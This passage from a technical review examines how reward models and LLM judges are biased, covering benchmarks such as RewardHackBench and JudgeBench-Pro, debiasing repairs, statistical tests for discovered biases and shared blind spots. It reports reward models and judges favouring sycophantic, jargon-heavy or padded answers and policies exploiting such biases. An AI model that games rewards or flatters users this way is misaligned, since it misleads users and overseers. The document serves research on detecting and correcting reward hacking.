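*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs of answers, one good and one flawed. Of these pairs, 784 concern law and compliance. Two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers for these. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to add one flaw while keeping its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the pairs. The flaws include invented court cases, needless legal jargon, a missing part of a legal test, a reversed burden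 of proof, and conclusions stripped of words such as "likely". The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an older instruction-following benchmark, and in more than half of them the flawed answer responds well to a different request.

Some of these flaws resemble the six trained biases. Needless jargon is a kind of polished language, and removing "likely" makes an answer more assertive. A reversed burden of proof has no counterpart among the six. The legal pairs don't really test for padding, because the two answers in each pair are about equally long.

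The results by category fit this only in part. For FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B, the added biases had their largest advantage over ordinary pairs, 6.2 points, in the category that includes the stripped conclusions. But they never did better than ordinary pairs in the category where polished writing hides errors. Scores rose most over the untrained models on answers to the wrong request. FsfairX gained 19.5 points there, 15.9 of them from ordinary pairs alone. RewardHackBench and *RewardExplainer* share two authors, so the benchmark is not fully independent of the repair.

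JudgeBiasBench overlaps more. Zhou, Huang and colleagues built it from human comparisons and 12 named bias types, nine of which apply to reward models (*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, 2026). For seven of the nine (length, authority, beauty, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness), they used Gemini 2.0 Flash to weaken the feature in the better answer and add it to the worse one. For gender and race, they put a phrase such as "I am a woman" before the better answer. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the altered pairs and dropped those where its choice no longer matched the original human preference.

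Length and assertiveness match two of the six trained biases. Concreteness covers numbers and complex terms, so it overlaps with precise-looking uncertainty and technical language. At least three of the nine types therefore resemble something in the training data. *RewardExplainer* reports only the average over the whole benchmark, so readers cannot tell how much of the gain came from the other types.

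### Learning to penalise the feature

A reward model can also raise its score on JudgeBiasBench by overcorrecting for a bias, much as it could raise its score on RewardBench 2's Focus subset by marking down long answers. Zhou and colleagues trained reward models on pairs with the same kinds of added bias as their benchmark. Their version of Llama-3.1-8B ranked 77.2% of the unaltered pairs correctly and 83.7% of the altered ones. A reward model trained without such pairs fell from 79.8% on the unaltered pairs to 60.0% on the altered ones.

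A reward model that ignored the added features should do about equally well on both kinds of pair. Doing better on the altered ones suggests that it learned to treat the features as signs of a bad answer. For most bias types, the feature belongs to the worse answer in both training and the test, so a reward model that marks down every confident answer would score very well. The training pairs for *RewardExplainer* have the same pattern by design. A test needs some pairs in which the better answer has the feature, or it can't distinguish a repair from a new bias in the opposite direction.

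### Retraining judges on their own biases

Lai and colleagues also used the biases they discovered for training, this time of LLM judges. They had Qwen2.5-72B rewrite the rejected answers in UltraFeedback, a large collection of comparisons, to show these biases. Then they trained two judges on the modified comparisons with direct preference optimisation. The table gives error rates on RewardBench.

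| Judge | No extra training | Original UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback with added biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 14.3% | 20.6% | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.5% | 23.2% | 20.3% |

The added biases look most useful when compared with the original data, which made both judges worse. Training with the added biases gave error rates only 1.0 and 1.2 points lower than those of the untrained judges. Mistral-7B's overall error rate changed little, but its error rate fell from 10.9% to 5.1% on reasoning and rose from 13.6% to 20.2% on safety.

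RewardBench was also where the search had found the biases, so this result is little evidence about unknown biases. The rewriting may have helped simply by making the comparisons harder. Ruling that out would require a control group whose rejected answers were changed in other ways.

### Whether a repair reaches other biases

Several experiments suggest that a repair works mostly on the biases it was built for. The cleanest comparison comes from Zhou and colleagues, who measured the share of correct rankings that become wrong after the biases are added. They trained three reward models on the same base, Qwen2.5-7B, with the same type of loss:

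| Training data | Correct rankings that the biases reverse |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 33.3% |
| With OffsetBias, an older debiasing dataset | 29.6% |
| With the bias types in the benchmark | 14.4% |

OffsetBias contains wrong answers with attractive surface qualities, so it was built with a similar aim. But training on it produced only about a fifth of the improvement that came from training on the tested types.

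Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison within RewardHackBench. Their repair, HARVE, is a linear correction like the one Fein and colleagues used, but it learns only from pairs the reward model ranked wrongly and changes the final scoring layer. For each of eight reward models, they repaired the three or four legal flaws the model handled worst and kept the other flaws as a check.

Accuracy on the repaired flaws rose by an average of 24 points in the paper's detailed results, although its text gives 21.1. Accuracy on the other flaws rose by 1 point. According to the text, all eight reward models improved on the other flaws, but three declined in the detailed results. The models had less room to improve on the other flaws because they already ranked about 80% of those pairs correctly, but the difference between the two gains is still very large.

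*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) comes closest to testing on unseen biases. It tests RBD-8B, a model that helps LLM judges correct biased verdicts and that was trained on four bias types: position, length, majority opinion and emotional tone. On three new types, RBD-8B made the results worse in five of nine combinations of judge and bias. The researchers chose these three types themselves rather than discovering them automatically.

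Tests on new prompts are more common. Fein and colleagues fitted their length correction on 293 prompts and tested it on 512 others, where the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. This shows that the correction works on new prompts, but not whether it would reduce a bias other than length.

These experiments differ in method and none is decisive, but together they support keeping some discovered biases out of training. A developer who sees a 24-point gain on the biases that were fixed has little reason to expect a similar gain elsewhere.

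### A benchmark made from discovered biases

Lai and colleagues also turned discovered biases into a test, JudgeBench-Pro. They started with the 620 pairs of JudgeBench and ten biases found in the small judge Qwen2.5-1.5B. Construction took three steps:

1. They rewrote every wrong answer ten times, once for each bias, which gave 6,200 variants.
2. Qwen3-32B judged each variant twice, with the answers in both orders. The 1,341 variants that it got wrong both times stayed in.
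3. Four people compared the answers and removed 163 variants in which both answers came to the same result. That left 1,178.

The third step shows why this kind of filter needs human review. About 12% of the variants that Qwen3-32B had apparently misjudged contained no wrong answer. An earlier language-model check of unfiltered rewrites gave a share of 8.5%. The checkers differed, but a higher share after filtering makes sense because a good judge has no reason to reject a correct answer.

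The five judges in the evaluation date from 2024 and 2025, so the error rates describe an earlier generation of models.

| Judge | Released | JudgeBench | JudgeBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37.4% | 67.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | June 2025 | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 27.4% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 23.4% | 47.5% |

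The paper uses 25.9% inconsistently, once as the average error rate on JudgeBench-Pro and once as the increase over JudgeBench. The detailed results support the second reading, since the average error rate rises from 27.36% to 53.22%, or by 25.9 percentage points.

Lai and colleagues conclude that biases from a small, cheap model can expose weaknesses in much larger ones. This is encouraging for anyone building a test on a small budget. But part of the 25.9-point increase comes from the filter, which would raise error rates even if the biases had no effect.

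### What happens when a model chooses the test items

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the filtering model gets 25 of 100 ordinary pairs wrong, and that a bias causes it to fail on 5 more. The filter keeps these 30 pairs. A second judge, which the bias doesn't affect, also gets 25 of the 100 wrong. Of its mistakes, 15 are among the 30 kept pairs, all on pairs that the filtering model would get wrong even without the bias. The second judge's error rate on the filtered set is therefore 15/30, or 50%, twice its rate on the full set. The increase comes from difficult pairs that both models get wrong, not from the bias.

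Separating the two effects in JudgeBench-Pro would require running the five judges on the unaltered versions of the same 1,178 pairs. Lai and colleagues instead compare the judges' results on the altered pairs with their results on all 620 original pairs.

Researchers had a similar debate about language benchmarks when high scores led them to use existing models to build harder tests. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies a filtering method called AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations, removes the test examples that most of them get right, and repeats this on what remains. The paper applies AFLite to four datasets, using 18 models.

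Filtering with stronger models produced harder tests for everyone. On one dataset where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. But the filtered tests had three problems:

- The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filtering model.
- Models built on the same base as the filtering model did especially badly.
- The remaining examples were more often ones on which human annotators disagreed.

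Phang and colleagues warn against using such tests to rank models without checking for these effects, though they don't reject the tests themselves. Qwen models supplied both the biases and the filter for JudgeBench-Pro, so judges from the Qwen family would probably start at a disadvantage on it. The evaluation includes no Qwen judges.

The same problem arises when researchers compare a reward model before and after a repair. A search keeps the biases that are strong in the model it examines, so the choice of model affects the result. This invented example gives the average strength of the biases that three separate searches found:

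| Search run on | Strength in the original | Strength in the repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Repaired model | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Unrelated model | 0.35 | 0.32 |

The repair appears to remove 58% of the bias in the first row but more than double it in the second. The first search can show which existing biases the repair weakened, and the second can show which biases remain or are new. The third search uses an unrelated model, so it doesn't favour either the original or the repaired one, and it shows a reduction of only 9%. An unrelated model is still an imperfect source, because many of its biases may be absent from the other two.

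The second search matters because a repair can bring out another bias, as the length penalty did in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues.

### Steps for a fresh test

No published study seems to have tested a debiasing method on automatically discovered biases with safeguards against all of these effects. A complete test would need roughly the following steps:

1. **Freeze the models.** These are the original reward model, the repaired one, and a control trained on the same amount of ordinary data. From here on, nobody changes their weights or the strength of a correction.
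2. **Search afterwards.** Run the same search, with the same budget, on the original, on the repaired model and on an unrelated reward model.
3. **Separate the known biases.** Finds that resemble something in the repair's training data get their own score, since they measure how well the training worked.
4. **Confirm on new prompts.** Include counterfactual pairs in which the better answer has the attribute.
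5. **Compare bias strength.** Score the same pairs with all the frozen models, and report the results of the three searches separately.
6. **Retire the set.** Once someone has used it to choose between versions of a method, it becomes development data.

The fourth step also corrects for luck. A search that tries hundreds of candidates will favour some whose strength it overestimated by chance. Suppose it measures a bias at 0.8 when the true average is 0.5. If the repair does nothing, the repaired model will score about 0.5 on new prompts, which looks like a 38% reduction. The original model therefore has to be measured on the new prompts too.

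For the fifth step, the number of biases matters more than the number of pairs. Ten thousand pairs can measure the strength of ten biases very precisely, but those biases are still only ten examples of what a repair might have missed. If a repair had no effect and each bias were equally likely to get stronger or weaker at random, at least eight of the ten would get weaker 5.5% of the time.

It is easy to get the last step wrong without noticing. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good versions of a repair on a test whose results have a standard error of 2 points. The highest-scoring version will, on average, score nearly 4 points above its true level. According to the main text of *HARVE*, Liu and colleagues chose the strength of their correction partly by its effect on RM-Bench. They then reported a gain on RM-Bench as evidence that the correction works in other areas. The gain may well be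 real, but RM-Bench was no longer an independent test of it.

Once a test set is retired, developers can train the reward model on it to correct those biases, then search for new ones to use in the next test. This settles much of the original dispute, but it leaves known faults in the reward model until the test is over.

### Comparing strength across two reward models

Comparing bias strengths also requires correcting for scale, because reward models have no common unit. Halving every reward leaves the ranking of answers unchanged but halves every bias strength R(A). Retraining or removing part of the scoring layer can change the scale in this way, so a repair can seem to weaken a bias when it has only shrunk the rewards.

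One solution is to compare the bias with the reward that real quality earns. Let M be the average lead of the better answer over the worse one on a fixed set of ordinary pairs ranked by people. Then

rescaled strength = R(A) / M

Here is an invented example:

| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Bias strength R(A) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Average lead M | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Rescaled strength | 0.25 | 0.30 |

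After the repair, the reward model is slightly more biased in the sense that matters for ranking answers. The raw figure fell by 40%, but the average lead fell by half, so the bias can now cancel 30% of a typical lead, up from 25%.

JudgeBiasBench reports a real case of the same problem. Adding biases lowered the better answer's average lead from 9.15 to 8.54 in the reward model Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and from 1.44 to 0.92 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM. The raw losses are similar, at 0.61 and 0.52 points, but they are 7% and 36% of the original leads. The second model also changed more of its correct rankings, 23.3% compared with 11.4%, although the two had been almost equally accurate on the unaltered pairs.

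The scale matters again once a policy trains on the rewards. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing the penalty for drifting from the starting model by that constant. If a repair halves the rewards and the penalty stays the same, the policy trains as though the penalty had doubled. It will exploit every bias less, including those the repair did not address. Comparing policies trained before and after a repair therefore requires rewards on the same scale, or a penalty adjusted to match.

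## Whether a reported bias is real

On a test set built around a false bias, a reward model loses points for rightly favouring the attribute, and a debiasing method gains points for removing a sensible preference. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* when they trained reward models to stop favouring five features of style. For vagueness and jargon, the models' disagreement with human raters fell by 22.8 and 17.1 percentage points. For sycophancy, it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the models already favoured sycophantic answers less often than people did.

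A reported bias can be false for three reasons. The measurement may be a fluke, the rewriter may have changed something besides the attribute, or the judge may be wrong that the attribute makes an answer worse.

### How strict the acceptance rule is

A search tests many candidates, so some with no effect will look like biases by chance. Lai and colleagues use a very lenient rule, keeping any candidate that raises the judge's error rate on JudgeBench at all. A candidate with no effect is about as likely to raise the measured error rate as to lower it, so if a search proposed 60 such candidates, about 30 would pass.

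JudgeBench has 620 pairs. For a judge that is wrong 40% of the time, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 620) ≈ 0.02

or about 2 percentage points. The comparison uses the same questions before and after the rewriting, so its precision depends on how many verdicts change. If a quarter of them flip at random, the standard error of the difference is also about 2 points. The table uses that figure to compare three rules for 60 candidates.

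| Rule | Rise needed (points) | Expected passes if none of the 60 has an effect | Chance of keeping a real 5-point bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rise | Above 0 | 30 | 99% |
| Significant at 5% | 3.3 | 3 | 80% |
| Significant at 5% after Bonferroni correction | 6.3 | 0.05 | 26% |

A candidate's p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the candidate had no effect. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of candidates. This keeps the chance of any false positives at or below 5%, but in this example it misses about three-quarters of the real biases.

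At least one of the biases reported for the judge Qwen3-8B could easily be due to chance. The search accepted "moral licensing", a term from psychology for good conduct that seems to excuse bad conduct, because the error rate rose from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three pairs out of 620. Lai and colleagues remeasured the error rate on the unaltered answers in each round, and it varied between 36.6% and 37.1%. The candidate would have failed if it had come up in either of the last two rounds. Most of the judge's 14 biases are more convincing, since nine of them raised the error rate by more than 5 percentage points.

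### Requiring agreement between rewriters

Wang and colleagues test the ten finalists for each topic on new prompts, pooling the edits of three rewriters, and apply a Bonferroni correction. A finalist passes only if its uncorrected p-values for the reward model and the judge are both below 0.005. The researchers say this step may be "overly conservative", but they care more about excluding false positives.

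The 17 remaining candidates then went through a partial conjunction test on another set of new prompts. This test asks whether an effect is present for at least two of the three rewriters, in case one of them made a systematic mistake. It puts the three p-values in order, p₁ < p₂ < p₃, and computes

p = 2 · p₂

Wang and colleagues use p₂ because one faulty rewriter could produce a very small p₁ by itself. If at most one rewriter shows a real effect, p₂ can be small only if at least one of the other two has a small p-value by chance. The probability that either of two such p-values falls below a given level is at most twice that level, which explains the factor of 2. They then multiply the result by 17 and require it to be below 0.01, so p₂ has to be below about 0.0003.

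This strictness may well have excluded a real bias, toward a "Notes:" section in the documentation of Python code. Adding one raised the reward by 0.77, 0.56 and 0.26 points with the three rewriters. Its p₂ for the reward model was about 0.002 before the corrections, which would look convincing in a study of a single attribute, but 0.074 after them, so the candidate failed. A test builder who can accept a few false entries could instead limit the expected share of false discoveries, as Ravuru and Srivastava did for their patterns in text.

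The test also has a gap, because it treats the reward model and the judge separately. In answers to believers in conspiracy theories, one of the ten confirmed biases is advice to document observations or gather evidence:

| Rewriter | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | +1.73 | 0.32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +2.08 | 0.55 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.17 | 0.11 |

Two rewriters' edits raised the reward and two rewriters' edits produced a low J(A), so the candidate passed both tests. But only GPT-5-mini's edits did both, as a bias requires. The same is true of the note on mistakes that get people caught, in answers to requests for help with a misdeed. To test whether the same rewriter's edits do both, a test builder could take the larger of each rewriter's two p-values and apply the partial conjunction test to the resulting three.

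### What else the rewriter changed

Disagreement between rewriters can also reveal a problem with the edits. For TikTok ideas, Wang and colleagues tested long, multi-sentence bullet points. GPT-5-mini's edits raised the reward by 6.37 points and Claude Haiku's by 0.27. Both rewriters worked from the same description, so they must have carried it out very differently.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose a correction for the changes that a rewriter makes without being asked. GPT-4o, for example, tends to fix typos whatever the instruction. Their method rewrites each response twice, once to reverse the attribute and once to restore it, and leaves the original out of the comparison. If the original response y has the attribute, the estimate is

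r(x, y rewritten without A, then with A again) − r(x, y rewritten without A)

Both versions have now been through the rewriter, so its habitual changes tend to cancel out. The order is reversed for responses that start without the attribute.

In one of their experiments, the attribute was starting with a vowel, which should make no difference to the reward. Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel, then scored the reviews with the reward model FsfairX. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe":

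| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewritten once | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewritten twice | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if starting with a vowel lowered the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, which is correct. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

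The double-rewrite correction can change how well a debiasing method appears to work. NCSOFT built a reward model to reduce several biases in FsfairX, including length bias. Its fix for length bias looks more successful in a comparison of average rewards for long and short responses than in the double-rewrite estimate. That estimate also suggests that NCSOFT's changes may have introduced a penalty for complexity. Processing 25,000 film reviews with the double-rewrite method cost about $60.

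The rewriter's side effects cancel only if they are the same whether it adds or removes the attribute, and if they change the reward by the same amount in both versions. The first condition fails if adding an attribute makes answers longer and removing it makes them shorter, because the difference in length then remains after both rewrites.

Double rewriting also doesn't help with the bare refusals in Wang and colleagues' data, because removing the added sentence restores the bare refusal. A placebo edit, which adds a neutral sentence of the same length, would be more useful. Suppose that adding a suggestion to see a professional raises the reward of a refusal by 2.8 points, and adding a neutral sentence raises it by 2.0. Only 0.8 points would be due to the suggestion.

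To save costs, Wang and colleagues treat the original answer as the version without the attribute, so each pair contains only one rewrite. They instruct the rewriters to change nothing else, and they also rely on agreement between rewriters and several checks. In one check, GPT-5-mini graded how minimal the edits were, and between 95% and 99% of each rewriter's edits scored 9 or 10 out of 10. But GPT-5-mini was also one of the three rewriters, so it was grading some of its own edits. In another check, a language model guessed the attribute from pairs of answers, and about 93% of its guesses had essentially the right meaning.

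Such checks can still miss an edit that changes who is speaking. In one original answer, the assistant said it couldn't verify information about a video game. The rewriter had to add a quotation from an official source, so it attributed that same statement to the game's developer.

### Changed answers and longer answers

Lai and colleagues ran two checks of their own. They first checked whether the teacher model had accidentally turned wrong answers into correct ones, in which case a judge that picked them would not be making a mistake. They used GPT-OSS-120B to compare the final answers in each pair. In a sample covering three biases, the answers matched in 40 of 610 original pairs (6.6%) and 157 of 1,838 rewritten pairs (8.5%). This difference of about 2 points can't explain the average rise of 6.9 points in the error rate, but it is larger than the whole rise for moral licensing.

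The other check concerned length. Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers to roughly their original length and measured the error rate again. They used RewardBench this time because truncation would have damaged too many JudgeBench answers. For comparison, they did the same with answers that the teacher had only made longer.

| Wrong answers | Error rate, Llama judge | Error rate, Mistral judge |
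|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9% | 34.7% |
| With discovered biases | 46.4% | 54.7% |
| With discovered biases, truncated | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Longer only | 58.5% | 65.7% |
| Longer only, truncated | 24.6% | 29.9% |

After truncation, the error rate with the discovered biases was still 2.2 points above the original on average, and Lai and colleagues conclude that length isn't the whole explanation. They are probably right, but truncation cut the rise by about nine-tenths, from almost 21 points. Length may account for most of the effect, or truncation may have removed the text that contained the bias.

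Truncation also makes an answer look unfinished, which should lower the error rate because the truncated answers are the wrong ones. Once truncated, the answers that were only longer had an error rate 2.5 points below the original. Compared with them, the discovered biases add 4.7 points. The teacher's instructions already limited length, but the rewritten answers were still almost a third longer than the originals. A cleaner test would use only rewrites of about the original length. The rewrites in JudgeBench-Pro come closer to this, at only 8.4% longer.

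### Whether the judge is right

Larger samples and cleaner edits don't help if the judge is wrong about what makes an answer worse, because a judge that keeps making the same mistake will still produce a tiny p-value.

The most doubtful of the ten confirmed biases is toward suggesting that believers in conspiracy theories speak with a mental health professional if the topic is causing them distress. This suggestion raised the reward by between 2.46 and 3.20 points, the largest average effect of the ten, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred the versions with it only 17% to 26% of the time. Its preference looks reasonable in one of the printed examples, where a user wants confirmation that the rapper Tupac is alive and hiding in Cuba and nothing in the message suggests distress. Many people would find the suggestion condescending.

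For some users, though, suggesting professional help is good practice. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, worked with psychologists and psychiatrists on seven criteria for replies to people with psychosis. A reply fails one criterion if it doesn't suggest professional help, and another if it labels the user's beliefs as delusional, so the wording matters too. If a test set treated the suggestion as a bias on all such prompts, it would penalise a reward model for a preference that clinicians share. The builder could separate prompts that show signs of distress or psychosis from the rest, and count the suggestion as a bias only where people agree that it makes the answer worse.

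Wang and colleagues did a final manual check, which the suggestion passed, to remove duplicates and any candidates they did not consider undesirable to people. They also print three random pairs for each of five random biases so that readers can assess them. They expect any capable, well-aligned judge to give similar results.

How far that expectation holds depends on the question the judge answers. Agreement with people is very high when the standard is explicit and the pairs are clear-cut. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a judge with a written rubric for each pair preferred the same answer as people in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. Agreement is lower on the psychosis criteria, which require more interpretation. Reese and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Their two human raters scored 0.80 with each other, and three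 LLM judges scored 0.56 to 0.75 with the human consensus. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reports similar values, from 0.63 to 0.72, for agreement between LLM judges and expert raters on emotional support.

Judges can also be stricter than experts. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) examined 232 disagreements between GPT-4o and clinicians. In the most common kind (19.8%), GPT-4o rated the potential for harm as high where a clinician saw best practice.

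On matters of taste, people may not share a single verdict for a model to match. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people compared arguments about a ban on single-use plastics. GPT-5-mini agreed with the majority on 72.0% of the pairs, but two people agreed with each other only 56.0% of the time. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), all seven people thought one answer was more cautious and the other more direct, but they split two to five on which was better. The 21 LLM judges split eight to thirteen. When people recognise an attribute but disagree on whether it makes an answer better, calling a preference for it a bias would impose one group's taste on the rest.

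Bharadwaj and colleagues provide the closest evidence on counterfactual pairs. They used the double-rewrite method to make pairs for length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, and collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs per feature. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, while three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. With such a judge, J(A) for sycophancy would be well above 0.5, so a search would never report it as a bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is newer and may favor sycophancy less, since it marked down answers that praised a conspiracy believer's vigilance, with a J(A) between 0.09 and 0.36.

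A reward model's strong preference isn't necessarily a bias. Reward models strongly favoured lists, but so did the human voters, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs.

Asking people about every candidate bias would be expensive, but asking only about the finalists could cost much less. With 100 pairs, the margin of error for a preference rate near 50% is about 10 points. That is precise enough to tell whether people are evenly split on an attribute or share a judge's strong dislike of it, such as the 21% preference rate for the mental health suggestion in one rewriter's edits.

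Some attributes make an answer neither better nor worse. Ending with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9 points with all three rewriters, and the judge's J(A) was 0.50 each time. The candidate failed the test because J(A) wasn't below 0.5. It is still a useful test item, because a reward model shouldn't add almost a point for a phrase that makes no difference. To include it, a builder would have to show that J(A) is close to 0.5, for example that its whole confidence interval lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Here the interval runs from 0.44 to 0.56 for each rewriter.

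### What to report for each bias

A test builder should publish enough detail about each bias for others to remove the ones they doubt and recompute the score. The table shows what such a record could contain, using Wang and colleagues' figures for two biases they confirmed.

| | Triple spaces | Mental health suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Political opinions | Belief in a conspiracy theory |
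| Candidates in the final test | 17 | 17 |
| Original answers with the attribute | 0.0% | 6.0% |
| Edited answers with the attribute | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| R(A) for each rewriter | +1.27, +1.20, +1.00 | +2.80, +3.20, +2.46 |
| J(A) for each rewriter | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.21, 0.26, 0.17 |
| R(A) after double rewriting or a placebo edit | Missing | Missing |
| Votes from outside raters | Missing | Missing |
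| R(A) on other topics | −3.68 to +2.37 | Missing |

The lack of outside votes matters a great deal for the mental health suggestion but little for triple spaces, which hardly anyone would defend. The choice of prompts matters more for triple spaces, because their effect on the reward varies by topic. They raise it most in answers about conspiracy theories and lower it most in workplace emails. The average effect over all 20 topics is only about +0.07 points, so a test that mixed the topics evenly would find almost no bias.

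## Whether the discovery tool and the debiasing method miss the same biases

A fresh test set can overstate how well a debiasing method works, even if it contains only real biases that nobody trained on. This could happen if the discovery tool mostly finds biases that are easy to put into words and the debiasing method mostly repairs the same kind. The test would then leave out most of the biases that the method fails to repair. A shared blind spot is a kind of bias that both the tool and the method miss for the same reason.

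### How far the test can be off

For each bias of a reward model, let F be 1 if the tool finds it and 0 if not, and let D be 1 if the debiasing method repairs it and 0 if not. The true repair rate is the average of D over all the biases. The test can only measure it over the biases that the tool found:

measured rate = average(F·D) / average(F)

The covariance of F and D is average(F·D) − average(F)·average(D). Subtracting the true rate from the measured rate therefore gives

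measured rate − true rate = covariance(F, D) / average(F)

If whether the tool finds a bias is unrelated to whether the method repairs it, the covariance is zero and the test is right on average, even when the tool finds only a small share of the biases. If the tool tends to find the biases that the method repairs, the test overstates how much the method repairs.

Here is an invented example with 100 biases. Within each group, the method repairs found and unfound biases equally often.

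| | Easy to describe | Hard to describe | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biases | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Repaired | 48 (80%) | 8 (20%) | 56 |
| Found | 30 (50%) | 2 (5%) | 32 |
| Found and repaired | 24 | 0.4 | 24.4 |

The true repair rate is 56%, but the test measures 24.4/32, or about 76%. The formula gives the same gap, since the covariance is 0.244 − 0.32 × 0.56 ≈ 0.065, and dividing by 0.32 gives 0.20. This can happen even if the tool and the method share no model or data, as long as both do badly on biases that are hard to describe.

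The error can also reverse a comparison between methods. A second method that repairs 60% of each group has a true rate of 60%, slightly better than the first method's. On the test, however, it would score 60%, far below the first method's 76%.

The covariance can also be negative. If a tool found 10% of the easy biases and 40% of the hard ones, it would find 22, of which the first method repairs 8. The measured rate would be 36%, below the true 56%. An adversarial search that mostly finds strange errors might have this effect. So might any search run on the repaired model, since it looks for the biases that the repair missed.

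### Agreement between two tools

Developers might hope to find out how much a tool misses by running a second one. Ecologists do something similar to count the fish in a lake. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. If the catches contain n₁ and n₂ fish, and m fish are in both, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose two tools each find 50% of the easy biases and 5% of the hard ones from the example, or 32 biases each. On average, both tools find the same 60 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15 easy biases and 40 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.1 hard ones, so the estimated total is 32 × 32 / 15.1, or about 68. Together they find 49 biases. A developer would conclude that the tools had found 72% of the total, when they had found 49%.

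This calculation still assumes that the tools work independently within each group. If both used the same language model and found 25 of the same biases, the estimate would drop to 41. A large overlap is therefore weak evidence that a list is nearly complete. A small overlap is also hard to interpret. If the second tool instead found 5% of the easy biases and 50% of the hard ones, only 2.5 biases on average would appear on both lists, and the formula would give about 294.

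### How blind spots come to be shared

The most direct way for discovery and debiasing to miss the same biases is to use the same language model, or closely related ones, for both. In *RewardExplainer*, GPT-4o wrote the first explanations the explainer learned from and, later, the rewrites for debiasing. Other OpenAI models did most of the remaining work, with GPT-5.4-mini editing answers to check the explanations and GPT-5.5 grouping and filtering the candidate biases. Any kind of flaw these models have trouble noticing will be missing from both the list of biases and the repair.

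The benchmarks partly test this. For two of the reward models, the added biases had a larger advantage over ordinary training data on JudgeBiasBench, where Google's Gemini made most of the alterations, than on RewardHackBench, where GPT-5-mini wrote the legal flaws. The repair therefore did not depend on recognising how OpenAI's models edit text. These results don't rule out that the repair misses the same biases as those models, because people chose the bias types in JudgeBiasBench beforehand.

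The discovery tool and the debiasing method can also miss the same bias when both rely on the same LLM judge to define quality. If that judge overrates sycophancy, as the three that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested did, the discovery tool would miss that bias. A debiasing method that used the judge to check training pairs would throw out correctly labelled pairs in which the worse answer is the sycophantic one.

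Sharing a source of prompts could also make both methods miss the same biases. *RewardExplainer* and the judges that Lai and colleagues retrained both used examples from UltraFeedback. If a discovery tool also sampled its prompts there, it and the debiasing method would both miss a bias that appears only on subjects that UltraFeedback doesn't cover.

Many discovery tools and debiasing methods also depend on descriptions of biases in words. A tool that searches this way can report only what a language model can describe, and a method that rewrites answers can add only features that somebody has described to the rewriter. Both would therefore miss the patterns that make some gibberish score highly.

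Published lists of biases further narrow the range of biases that language models are likely to suggest, because their training data includes these lists. The influence is explicit in *RewardExplainer*, where one of the two training sets on known reward hacking comes from Bharadwaj and colleagues.

### A repair that doesn't name any biases

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, avoid lists of biases. Their method, Crome, has a language model name what makes an answer good instead of what a reward model might overrate. They developed it at Google DeepMind, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the language model. It adds two kinds of training pairs to UltraFeedback:

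- **Changes in quality.** Gemini names qualities that matter for the answer, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites a good answer to make it worse in one of them, or a weak answer to make it better. The reward model learns to rank the better version higher.
- **Ties.** The program attaches two existing answers to an unrelated prompt. Neither answers it, so the reward model learns to give both the same score.

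For a tie, the loss is

−½ · [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ]

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points. Before training, the team removes new pairs that an ordinary reward model already handles confidently and correctly.

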